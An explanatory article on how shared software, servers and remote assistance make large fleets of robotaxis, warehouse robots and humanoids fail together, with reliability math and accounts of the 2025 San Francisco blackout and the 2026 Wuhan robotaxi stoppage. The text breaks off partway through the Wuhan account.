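# Systemic risks of large fleets of networked robots

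## What makes a fleet of robots one infrastructure?

A robot fleet is a large number of robots that run shared software and depend on the same remote services, usually under one company. Robotaxis (driverless taxis), shelf-carrying warehouse robots, humanoids, and robot lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners increasingly work this way. Each robot has its own motors, sensors and computer. It also stays connected to the company's servers (the back end), which collect its reports and send it instructions, maps and software.

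An older kind of factory robot needs none of this. An installer loads a program and the arm repeats it for years. When it breaks, the arm beside it keeps working, and anyone who wants to tamper with ten arms has to go to each one in person. A fleet is infrastructure in the sense that its separate robots depend on a few shared things, much as the houses on a street depend on one water main.

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one fault or event that disables many machines at once. For example, a server outage can stop every robotaxi that relies on that server, whereas a worn wheel bearing stops only one. Systemic risk is the broader risk that a failure spreads through shared parts and disrupts a whole service or the people who depend on it. A common-cause failure can occur without such disruption, as it would if every vacuum cleaner of one brand failed to start on the same evening.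 The effects spread further when nearly 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stalled in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. According to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026), regulators responded by temporarily tightening the rules, which also affected Baidu's competitors.

### A robot's working day

Agility Robotics, an American company, supplies humanoids to warehouses and factories as a service. Customers pay for the robots' work, and Agility runs the software behind them. In the abstract for their March 2026 conference talk, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, Agility engineers Corpuz and Bogle (2026) write that the software for designing and running the robots' tasks is hosted on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. In their slides, Bogle and Corpuz (2026) describe a humanoid as an ordinary networked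 computer with modest processing power and bad WiFi, and list its ability to move as the "only difference".

Agility splits the back end in two. One half, called Arc, manages the work by handling settings, tasks and the order in which the robots do them. The other half manages the robots as devices and covers their identity, security, communications and software delivery.

At the start of the day, the robot boots from its firmware, the software stored on a device that runs its hardware. It then opens an encrypted connection to the back end. In Agility's design, the device always initiates the connection, so it doesn't have to accept connections from unknown machines. Next, the robot proves which robot it is. Every device has a unique identity that soon expires and that the company can revoke, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen robot or a copied credential. However, because the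 robot must keep renewing its identity, it depends on the service that renews it.

Once the back end has accepted the robot, Arc can send it work, such as moving bins from a shelf to a conveyor. A robotaxi would instead get maps and a passenger's booking. The connection stays open for a long time and often drops, so Agility requires commands that do no harm if they arrive twice. Otherwise, a robot that lost its connection halfway through a job might receive the order again and move a second bin.

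All day the robot produces telemetry, the data it sends to the back end about itself and its surroundings. Agility wants this data in close to real time. When the WiFi fails, the robot stores messages and sends them later, and the two sides then reconcile their records. Until then, the company lacks some current information about the robot. Bogle and Corpuz recommend that the system mark the robot's condition as unknown during such a gap, which is safer than assuming the last report still holds.

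Robots can send telemetry even when the customer owns them rather than rents them. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics, a robot security company, took apart a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, and monitored its network traffic. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports persistent connections that sent sound, images, spatial data and motor data to outside servers without telling the user. A robot can therefore belong to a fleet without its owner noticing. The study covered one model as of September 2025, and Unitree may have changed the software since.

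Sooner or later the robot meets something its software cannot resolve, such as a blocked lane or a police officer waving. It can then request remote assistance, in which people elsewhere answer its questions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, insists that this is different from remote driving. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company says its agents do not watch the cars continuously. The car sends a specific question, an agent answers, and the driving software can use the advice or reject it. A separate team in the United States deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

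Robots can also get help without a network. Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan, which picks goods out of crowded shelves, passes the job to a person when it fails. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of the 5,157 picks it attempted from January to March 2025. About 19% of requests went to people because the software had found no workable plan. This fallback should survive an internet outage that would cut off a remote agent, because the worker is in the same building.

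The day ends with a remote update, also called an over-the-air update, which sends new software or firmware to robots over a network. Before accepting the update, the robot checks that it was signed with the company's signing key, a secret the company uses to mark software as its own. Agility's updates can also deliver AI models, calibrations, settings, passwords and other credentials. The company specifies the state it wants, and software configures each device to match. Chargers and safety systems are on the same platform as the robots, so a mistake on that platform could in principle affect the robot, its power supply and the equipment that protects the people around it.

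### What still works when the connection drops

Anything that has to happen within a fraction of a second runs on the robot, because communicating with a remote center takes too long. Agility, for example, keeps perception, movement control and the robot's learned skills on board. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to an American operations center and 250 milliseconds to one abroad, so a question and its answer take at least 0.3 seconds, not counting the time the agent needs to read the question. A car at 50 km/h covers about four meters in 0.3 seconds, which is acceptable when the car needs advice about a closed road but not when it needs to brake.

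A robotaxi that loses its connection can still see, steer and brake, but it cannot get a new booking or an answer from an agent. If it then meets a situation it cannot resolve alone, it should come to a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition. This is usually the right outcome for one car, but less obviously so when a hundred cars do it on the same roads.

An Agility humanoid can keep its balance and store its telemetry while offline. New tasks come from Arc, so how long the robot can keep working offline depends on how much work it already has.

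Warehouse transport robots probably depend more on central coordination. Amazon coordinates their movements with a shared AI model called DeepFleet, which it compares to a traffic management system for a congested city. A robot that loses contact with the coordinator can stop safely, but it is harder to justify letting it keep driving through crowded aisles on a route the coordinator can no longer change. Amazon's Proteus, which finds its own way around employees in open areas, is better equipped to work alone.

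Household robots differ in how much they depend on a network. A typical robot vacuum has a start button and can clean a floor without a connection, though the owner loses the phone app and any schedules or room maps stored in it. A lawnmower that follows a buried wire needs no connection to find the edge of the lawn. Some newer mowers steer by satellite and receive a correction signal over the mobile network. If they lose that signal, they may have to wait until it returns.

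### How large the fleets are

DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported for Semafor that Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, with an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The report relies on people familiar with the plans, as Stumpf (2026) points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Waymo's own figure, from 17 February 2026, was 3,000.

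The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its unaudited quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles on 31 July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), though that total may include vehicles other than robotaxis. Caixin put WeRide's robotaxis within China at about 1,000 at the end of April. Baidu, whose fleet stalled in Wuhan, has not disclosed how many vehicles it has.

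Warehouse fleets are far larger. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had a million robots across more than 300 sites. That is roughly 3,300 per site, so an average Amazon warehouse has about as many robots as a leading robotaxi company has cars. In October 2026 Amazon still put the total at "over a million". Most of these robots move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp things, according to an Amazon executive cited by Huxiu.

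Only shipment estimates are available for humanoids, and they differ widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at just over 22,000 in the first half of 2026. For the same period, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also lists another research firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a different industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China. The counters may define humanoids differently, but nobody doubts that shipments are rising. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) gives a later Counterpoint count of more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 16,000 installations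 in all of 2025 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

A shipped humanoid may not be working in a fleet. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the production of training data, and only 5% went to warehouses and logistics. Market concentration may matter more for systemic risk than the total number shipped. Counterpoint Research attributes 43% of shipments to AgiBot and 31% to Unitree, so two Chinese vendors supplied about three quarters of the new machines. AgiBot says it had produced 20,000 humanoids as of September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

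Household robots outnumber all of these, with sales of robot vacuum cleaners alone in the tens of millions. But sales totals overstate the size of the fleet, because they include machines that owners never connected or have since thrown away.

### What the machines share

The table compares a robot that works alone and offline with a robot of similar build in a fleet.

| | Single offline machine | Fleet member |
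|---|---|---|
| Software version | Perhaps the same as others of its model, but it changes only when someone visits | Often the same as thousands of others, and one release can change them all |
| Keys | A local password, if any | Its own identity, but one signing key may vouch for the software of every robot |
| Servers | None | One back end for tasks, identity and updates, often on rented computers |
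| Mobile network | None | The same carrier, or the same site WiFi, as the robots around it |
| Remote staff | None; help comes from people on the spot | A small pool of agents who serve the whole fleet |
| Vendor | Needed for spare parts and repairs | Needed every day; its decisions and its finances affect all the robots together |

The offline machines in the left-hand column can also fail from common causes. Two machines of the same model have the same design flaws, and a bad batch of batteries will affect both. But such flaws tend to show up at different times, as parts wear out or unusual conditions arise, and a repairer who has seen the first case can often warn the other owners. In a networked fleet, the same failure can occur in every machine within minutes.

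Different companies' robots also share some infrastructure. Agility offers Arc either as a separate copy for each customer or as one copy that several customers use, in which case warehouses belonging to unrelated businesses depend on the same running program. Both forms depend on Amazon's cloud, as do many other companies' services. Bogle and Corpuz equate dependence on the cloud with "blast radius", the engineering term for how much stops when one part fails.

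Companies accept this exposure because connection is worth a lot to them and to their customers. It speeds up repair, which matters to Agility's engineers because they rank quick recovery above the prevention of every failure. Quick recovery is hardly possible if a technician has to travel to each robot to diagnose the fault. Connection also allows data from some robots to improve the whole fleet. Amazon trained DeepFleet on records of how stock moves through its sites and expects the model to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. The company chose to report that figure, and connection explains only part of it, but it is still some evidence of lower risk because insurers have money at stake when they set premiums.

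A fleet can reduce the number of people needed to supervise each robot. Waymo, the clearest example, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. But Amazon needs 30% more people in maintenance, reliability and engineering jobs at its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana.

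## How does sharing software and services change the odds of failure?

Sharing software and services can make robots fail at the same time without making any one of them fail more often. A robot that stopped once every thousand hours before joining a fleet may still stop that often afterward, but some of its stops will coincide with those of every other robot. An operator who tracks only the average failure rate will see nothing unusual until a mass failure.

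Reliability engineers first worked on this problem in nuclear power plants, whose safety depends on a pump and its backup not failing together. Zio (2025) gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as an example of a common-cause failure. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model splits a machine's failure rate into a rate for failures of that machine alone and a rate for failures that hit all the machines at once. The second rate, as a fraction of the total, is β (beta). If β is 0.01, one in a hundred of a machine's failures has a cause that also makes all the others fail.

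Identical software does not by itself produce a high β. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several machines to that cause, and they list "same software" as a coupling factor. If a robotaxi fleet's software handles fallen trees badly, only the cars that come across a fallen tree will stop. The whole fleet will stop in the same hour only if the trigger also reaches every car, as a server outage or a faulty update can.

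### Three thousand robots

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 robots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour, an average of 3 robots stop per hour. This average is the same whether or not the stops are connected, because it is the sum of the robots' individual chances.

Connections between the stops do change the spread around that average. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical hour lies from the average, and its square is the variance. Let N be the number of robots, p the chance that one of them stops, and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two, which is 0 if they stop independently and 1 if they always stop together. Each robot adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and each pair adds a further 2ρp(1 − p). Since N robots form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, the total is:

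variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the robots stop independently, the bracket equals 1, the variance is 2.997 and the standard deviation is about 1.7. Most hours have between one and five stops, and an hour with 20 stops would occur less than once in a million years.

If β is 0.01, the correlation between two robots is also almost exactly 0.01. Two robots stop together mainly when the common cause occurs, which has a probability of βp, and dividing that by the variance of one robot (very nearly p) gives β. The bracket becomes 1 + 2,999 × 0.01, or about 31, and the standard deviation rises to about 9.6. A correlation of 1% can have such a large effect because 3,000 robots form about 4.5 million pairs.

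Hours with a dozen stops remain uncommon despite the figure of 9.6, because nearly all the extra variance comes from hours in which all 3,000 robots stop. The probability of such an hour is βp, or 0.00001, so it happens about once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years of continuous operation. In all other hours the average is 2.97 stops instead of 3, a difference too small for an operator to notice.

The table shows other values of β and what happens if the company splits the 3,000 robots into ten fleets of 300 that share nothing with each other.

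| Arrangement | Average stops per hour | Standard deviation | Mass stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fleet, β = 0 | 3 | 1.7 | Practically never |
| One fleet, β = 0.001 | 3 | 3.5 | All 3,000 robots, once in 1,000,000 hours |
| One fleet, β = 0.01 | 3 | 9.6 | All 3,000 robots, once in 100,000 hours |
| One fleet, β = 0.1 | 3 | 30 | All 3,000 robots, once in 10,000 hours |
| Ten independent fleets, β = 0.01 | 3 | 3.5 | 300 robots at a time, once in 10,000 hours |

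Splitting the fleet into ten reduces the standard deviation as much as cutting β to a tenth would, but the average number of robot stops stays the same. Mass stops become ten times smaller and ten times more frequent, so the split is worthwhile only if the company considers one stop of 3,000 robots worse than ten stops of 300. The ten fleets must also be independent, which they are not if they all rent servers from the same cloud provider.

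Adding robots doesn't remove the variation that comes from a common cause either. If robots stop independently, the share of the fleet out of action varies less and less as the fleet grows, but with β at 0.01, the standard deviation of that share levels off at about 0.3% of the fleet. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for fleets of AI agents that share one underlying model. Adding agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level. Their paper is about finance and its numbers are illustrative, but the argument only requires a shared cause, so it applies to robots too.

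Estimating β for a real fleet is much harder. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, uses a checklist of 37 questions to arrive at a β of 0.5% to 5% for the computers that make safety decisions, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary and that even designers struggle to answer some of the questions. The checklist is also meant for industrial safety equipment. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to the software of digital control systems, but a driverless car meets far more varied conditions than a control system in a plant. The 1% in the example is therefore a reasonable number for illustrating the calculation, but not an estimate for a real fleet.

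The model also assumes that a common cause disables every machine. Real common causes often disable only some machines, as in Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan. A more realistic model would include partial failures of different sizes, and the probability of the largest might be lower than βp.

### When harm grows faster than the number of stops

Suppose repair crews can restart 60 robots an hour. If 300 robots stop, the crews finish in five hours, the average robot waits two and a half hours, and the company loses 750 robot-hours. If 3,000 stop, the work takes 50 hours, the average wait is 25 hours, and the company loses 75,000 robot-hours. Ten times as many stops cause a hundred times the loss. Ten separate failures of 300 robots each would lose the company only 7,500 robot-hours in total. This is the main argument for splitting a fleet, though it weakens if the company can call in more crews in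 an emergency.

Drivers can get around one stopped car, but if stopped cars also block the alternative routes, nobody can get past, including the people sent to move the cars. In a warehouse, idle robots can take over the work of the first few that stop. Once no idle robots remain, every further stop delays orders.

Remote assistance depends on spare capacity too. Waymo's roughly 70 agents could serve 3,000 cars in February 2026 because few cars need help at once. If a third of those cars had needed help at the same time, each agent would have had about 14 to handle. Cars that wait in the road for help can then block other cars, which need help as well. Zio classes this as a cascading failure rather than a common-cause failure, because the components share a load and when one fails, the load on the others rises. Zio's example is the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. A mass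 failure of robots could begin with a common cause and then grow through a cascade.

Some failures do little more harm when they happen together. If 3,000 robot vacuum cleaners fail on the same evening, the floors stay dirty, which is hardly worse than the same failures spread over a year. For such machines, the average number of failures may be nearly all that matters, unless they overheat or an intruder uses them to spy on their owners.

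### One kind of software or several?

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* of a similar problem in computer security, the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94% of consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. They called this a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop. They argued that the Slammer and Nimda worms spread quickly because nearly all the computers had the same weaknesses. Spare machines protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach the spares as well. Geer and colleagues therefore called for more than one kind of computer and more than one operating system.

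Critics replied that diversity costs more and adds security work. Dave Aucsmith, answering Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), pointed out that airlines standardize their aircraft to make purchasing, operation and maintenance cheaper, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. The analyst firm RedMonk conceded that a mixture of systems might be less exposed to a rare mass failure, but said it would give staff more vulnerabilities to monitor. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Gartenberg argued that a business with several operating systems has the security problems of them all.

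Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later came to agree with much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he notes that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, settings and antivirus software. He also doubts that two systems are much better than one, and thinks one system run by experts is safer than two run by people with less expertise.

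A robot fleet probably has less of the accidental variety that slowed the Storm worm, because the operator tries to keep versions and settings uniform. But the argument about cost is at least as strong for robots. If Waymo ran a second, separately developed driving system in half its cars, it would need another set of engineers and tests, and each system would learn from only half the miles.

Schneier also objects that a network is about as secure as its weakest component, so a second system gives attackers another way in. This is right when breaking into either system does all the damage, for example when a thief wants customer records and both systems hold a copy. It is less convincing when the worst outcome is losing every robot at once, because the attacker would have to defeat both systems.

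Two systems can also have more in common than they appear to. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately at two universities from the same specification, and ran a million tests. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million cases. Knight and Leveson's result means that designers can't count on that figure. Rival robot brands may also use the same cloud service, mobile carrier or chip supplier, which adds to the problem.

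*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) proposes keeping the software monoculture but adding automated diversity. For example, software can arrange the same program differently in each machine's memory, so that an attack tailored to one machine fails on the next. This keeps most of the savings from standardization. It would do little against a mistake in the program's logic, which every copy would still contain, or against a failure of the shared back end.

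### Can tightly connected systems be made safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a disaster can happen without an attacker or gross negligence. He developed this view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in the book *Normal Accidents*. The systems at risk combine interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that are hard to foresee, with tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the rest. Perrow wrote that the combination "inevitably will produce an accident", though *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* objects that these properties can't cause an accident on their own. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for health care workers, interprets Perrow's view to mean that a major accident becomes more probable over time regardless of what people do to increase safety.

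A robotaxi fleet seems tightly coupled, because its cars depend on the same back end and agents and share streets with one another and with everyone else. Household robots are less tightly coupled, since an owner can usually switch one off without affecting the others.

The theory is difficult to test, however. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record, however long, rules out a future normal accident. An accident wouldn't settle the matter either unless people agreed that the system was complex and tightly coupled. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that these concepts are too poorly defined to show which accidents the theory covers, that it applies to very few accidents, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow's two properties still help identify where a fleet may be fragile, but they don't show that a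 disaster is bound to happen or when it would.

### Fewer crashes and a worse rare event

The same connections that spread a fault can also spread its correction. When a robotaxi makes a mistake, the company can correct the software in every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

Suppose that shared learning halves each robot's chance of stopping in the invented fleet, while β is 0.01. The average falls from 3 stops an hour to 1.5, but the standard deviation is about 6.8, four times that of 3,000 independent robots. The whole fleet stops about once in 200,000 hours. This fleet has half as many ordinary failures as separate machines, but it can also fail all at once, which separate machines would practically never do.

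Robotaxi data strongly support the first half of this picture. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, compared with human drivers in the same areas. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The reduction in injury crashes was largest for single-vehicle crashes (97%) and smallest for rear-end collisions (48%).

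Independent researchers at IIHS, an American safety institute funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS also estimated which minor crashes a typical person would report to the police, and found 68% fewer of those. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

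These figures cover only Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator, but compares only the types of crashes, not how often they happen. The crash rates also don't prove that fleet learning is responsible, because a robotaxi has better sensors than a person and never drives drunk. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

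Crash data are of almost no use for estimating the chance that many cars fail together. A car that stops in the road enters Waymo's figures only if something hits it, so a hundred cars could block a district for hours without changing the crash rate. The figures also combine data from many software releases, and the next release may contain a fault that none of the earlier ones had. Waymo's confidence intervals come from a Poisson model, which assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate. The intervals show how precisely Waymo knows its past crash rate, but they don't account for the chance that a sudden event causes hundreds of crashes at once.

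Driving more miles does little to show how often a whole fleet will fail at once. In an hour, 3,000 cars provide 3,000 hours of evidence about ordinary failures but only one hour of evidence about fleet-wide failures. To be 95% confident that fleet-wide failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours, a company would need about 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years. Waymo's driverless service has been open to the public only since 2020, which is little more than 50,000 hours. Groups of robotaxis have already stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, similarly concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates needed for software on which lives depend.

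The known benefit is nevertheless large. Waymo estimates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. A single event would cancel that out only if it caused injury crashes in more than a fifth of the roughly 4,000 cars Waymo had in October 2026. A fault that only stopped the cars would be unlikely to do that, but one that affected steering or braking at speed might. The calculation leaves out harms other than injury crashes, such as stopped robotaxis delaying an ambulance by blocking its route.

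## Why have whole groups of robotaxis stopped at once?

Groups of robotaxis stopped in traffic at the same time in San Francisco in December 2025, in Wuhan in March 2026 and in San Francisco again in July 2026, each time with a different trigger. In December, a power cut put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than its staff could handle. Police in Wuhan blamed a "system failure" at Baidu, but details of the failure remain undisclosed. In July, heavy traffic after a fireworks show trapped dozens of Waymo's cars, and some ran out of charge.

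### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The most detailed account of what the robotaxis did is Waymo (2026), a 30 January filing that answered questions from the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. 829 of the company's cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The company introduced this check early on, "out of an abundance of caution", according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the blackout. The check had worked in smaller outages, but on 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent enough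 confirmation requests to create a backlog.

Some traffic signals were out by noon, but Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 3 PM, it began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, requests from the cars rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. It reopened the next day, except where the power was still out.

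Over those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops in the affected area that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, which is at least 120 seconds during which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, and some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo says that not all of the stops were related to dark signals, since congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary delays such as a crowded merge can also hold a car up for two minutes. It also says that confirming whether a car needed the help it got would require an expert review of each stop.

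These caveats are fair, and each is a reason to think 1,593 overstates the problem. But the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, and it doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from an hour-long one. A car that blocked an intersection for half an hour before it got its answer is among the 96%. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

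SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This must be a count of stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo says in its filing that it cannot speculate about first responders' experience, and mentions only two cars that first responders moved themselves.

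Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. The city's emergency managers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One 911 dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026). At 5:46 PM, nine minutes before Waymo suspended its service, the mayor texted the company's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes further texts over the next three hours, so the trouble continued after the suspension.

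Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* dates the first complaint to the city about an immobile robotaxi to shortly after 2:30 PM, more than three hours before the suspension. One complaint doesn't refute Waymo's statement that the early hours went smoothly, but it was an early sign of trouble.

Waymo and the city mostly measure different things. Waymo counts stops across its whole fleet, nearly all of which ended without a retrieval. The city looks at emergencies, where three badly placed cars out of 829 can do serious harm.

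### Too many questions at once

In comments published by Fortune, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at the same time. He did not think the cars' software had failed, and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems.

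The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered several explanations before Waymo had given its own. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. He also suspected poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests when there are too many for the staff, a weakness he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Such systems can make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo has since confirmed that there was a backlog of requests, but not that it managed the queue badly.

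A simple calculation shows how such a backlog can arise. It uses the 829 cars from the blackout, along with the 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles that Waymo reported for February 2026, which may not match the night of the blackout. The other assumptions are invented:

- Each agent answers one request a minute, so the 70 agents can answer 70 a minute.
- The 2,171 cars elsewhere send 36 requests a minute, or about one per car per hour, and the agents serve these first.
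- All 829 cars are in the blackout area at the same time. Each asks for help after every 5 minutes of driving and stands still until it has an answer.

On an ordinary day, each of the 3,000 cars would send a request about once an hour, for a total of 50 a minute, which the agents could handle with time to spare. During the blackout, the agents have only 34 answers a minute left for the 829 cars. If every car got its answer within a minute, the cars would send about 138 requests a minute, four times what the agents can handle.

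The queue grows, but not forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, gives the point at which it settles. The law states that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Here, each car drives for 5 minutes and then waits R minutes for its answer, and 34 cars a minute complete this cycle:

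829 = 34 × (5 + R)

The response time, R, is therefore about 19 minutes. Applied to the waiting cars alone, the same law gives 34 × 19.4, or about 660 cars standing still, while only 170 are moving. If no cars are waiting at the start, the backlog grows to about 420 cars after 5 minutes and about 630 after 15.

The backlog disappears if each car sends a request less than about once every 24 minutes, because 829 cars then send fewer than 34 requests a minute. Above that rate, the wait rises steeply, but it gives little warning beforehand. If the cars went from one request an hour to one every 30 minutes, the agents would be busier but would still answer in about a minute. A company that wants to act early therefore has to track the number of requests as well as the wait.

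| Change to the example | Response time | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 minutes | 660 |
| Half of the answers don't get a car moving | 44 minutes | 740 |
| 140 agents instead of 70 | 3 minutes | 310 |
| Cars ask after every 10 minutes of driving | 14 minutes | 490 |
| Cars ask after every 30 minutes of driving | About 1 minute | About 30 |
| Only 150 cars in the area | About 1 minute | About 25 |

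The second row illustrates Smith's point about queue management. He noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent answers the second car in a line before the first, the second car still can't move. Smith suspects that such gridlock is hard to resolve when a company treats each car as independent.

Twice as many agents would still leave 310 cars stopped in the road. It helps more to have fewer cars in the area, as Koopman recommended, or to have each car send fewer requests, as Waymo chose. The company has set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. The drawback is that cars will cross more dark intersections without an agent's confirmation. How much this matters depends on how often agents used to tell cars not to go,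 and Waymo's filing has no figure for that.

The actual night had 1,593 stops in 11 hours, or about 145 an hour, far fewer than the 2,000 or so an hour that the example would produce. The cars probably sent requests less often than every 5 minutes, and they were not all in the area at once.

A bigger fleet could cope better with a blackout in one city, because all its agents can help there. If Waymo reached its planned 20,000 cars and kept the same ratio of agents to cars, it would have about 467 agents on duty. The usual requests from elsewhere would leave about 150 of them free for the 829 cars in San Francisco, just enough to prevent a backlog. This advantage would disappear if the San Francisco fleet grew as fast as the rest, or if every city had trouble on the same evening.

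### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 PM that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city in late 2024, according to Caixin, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped. It is unclear how many of the other cars were on the road that evening.

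Some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, with their hazard lights flashing. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports multiple rear-end collisions. The police said nobody was hurt.

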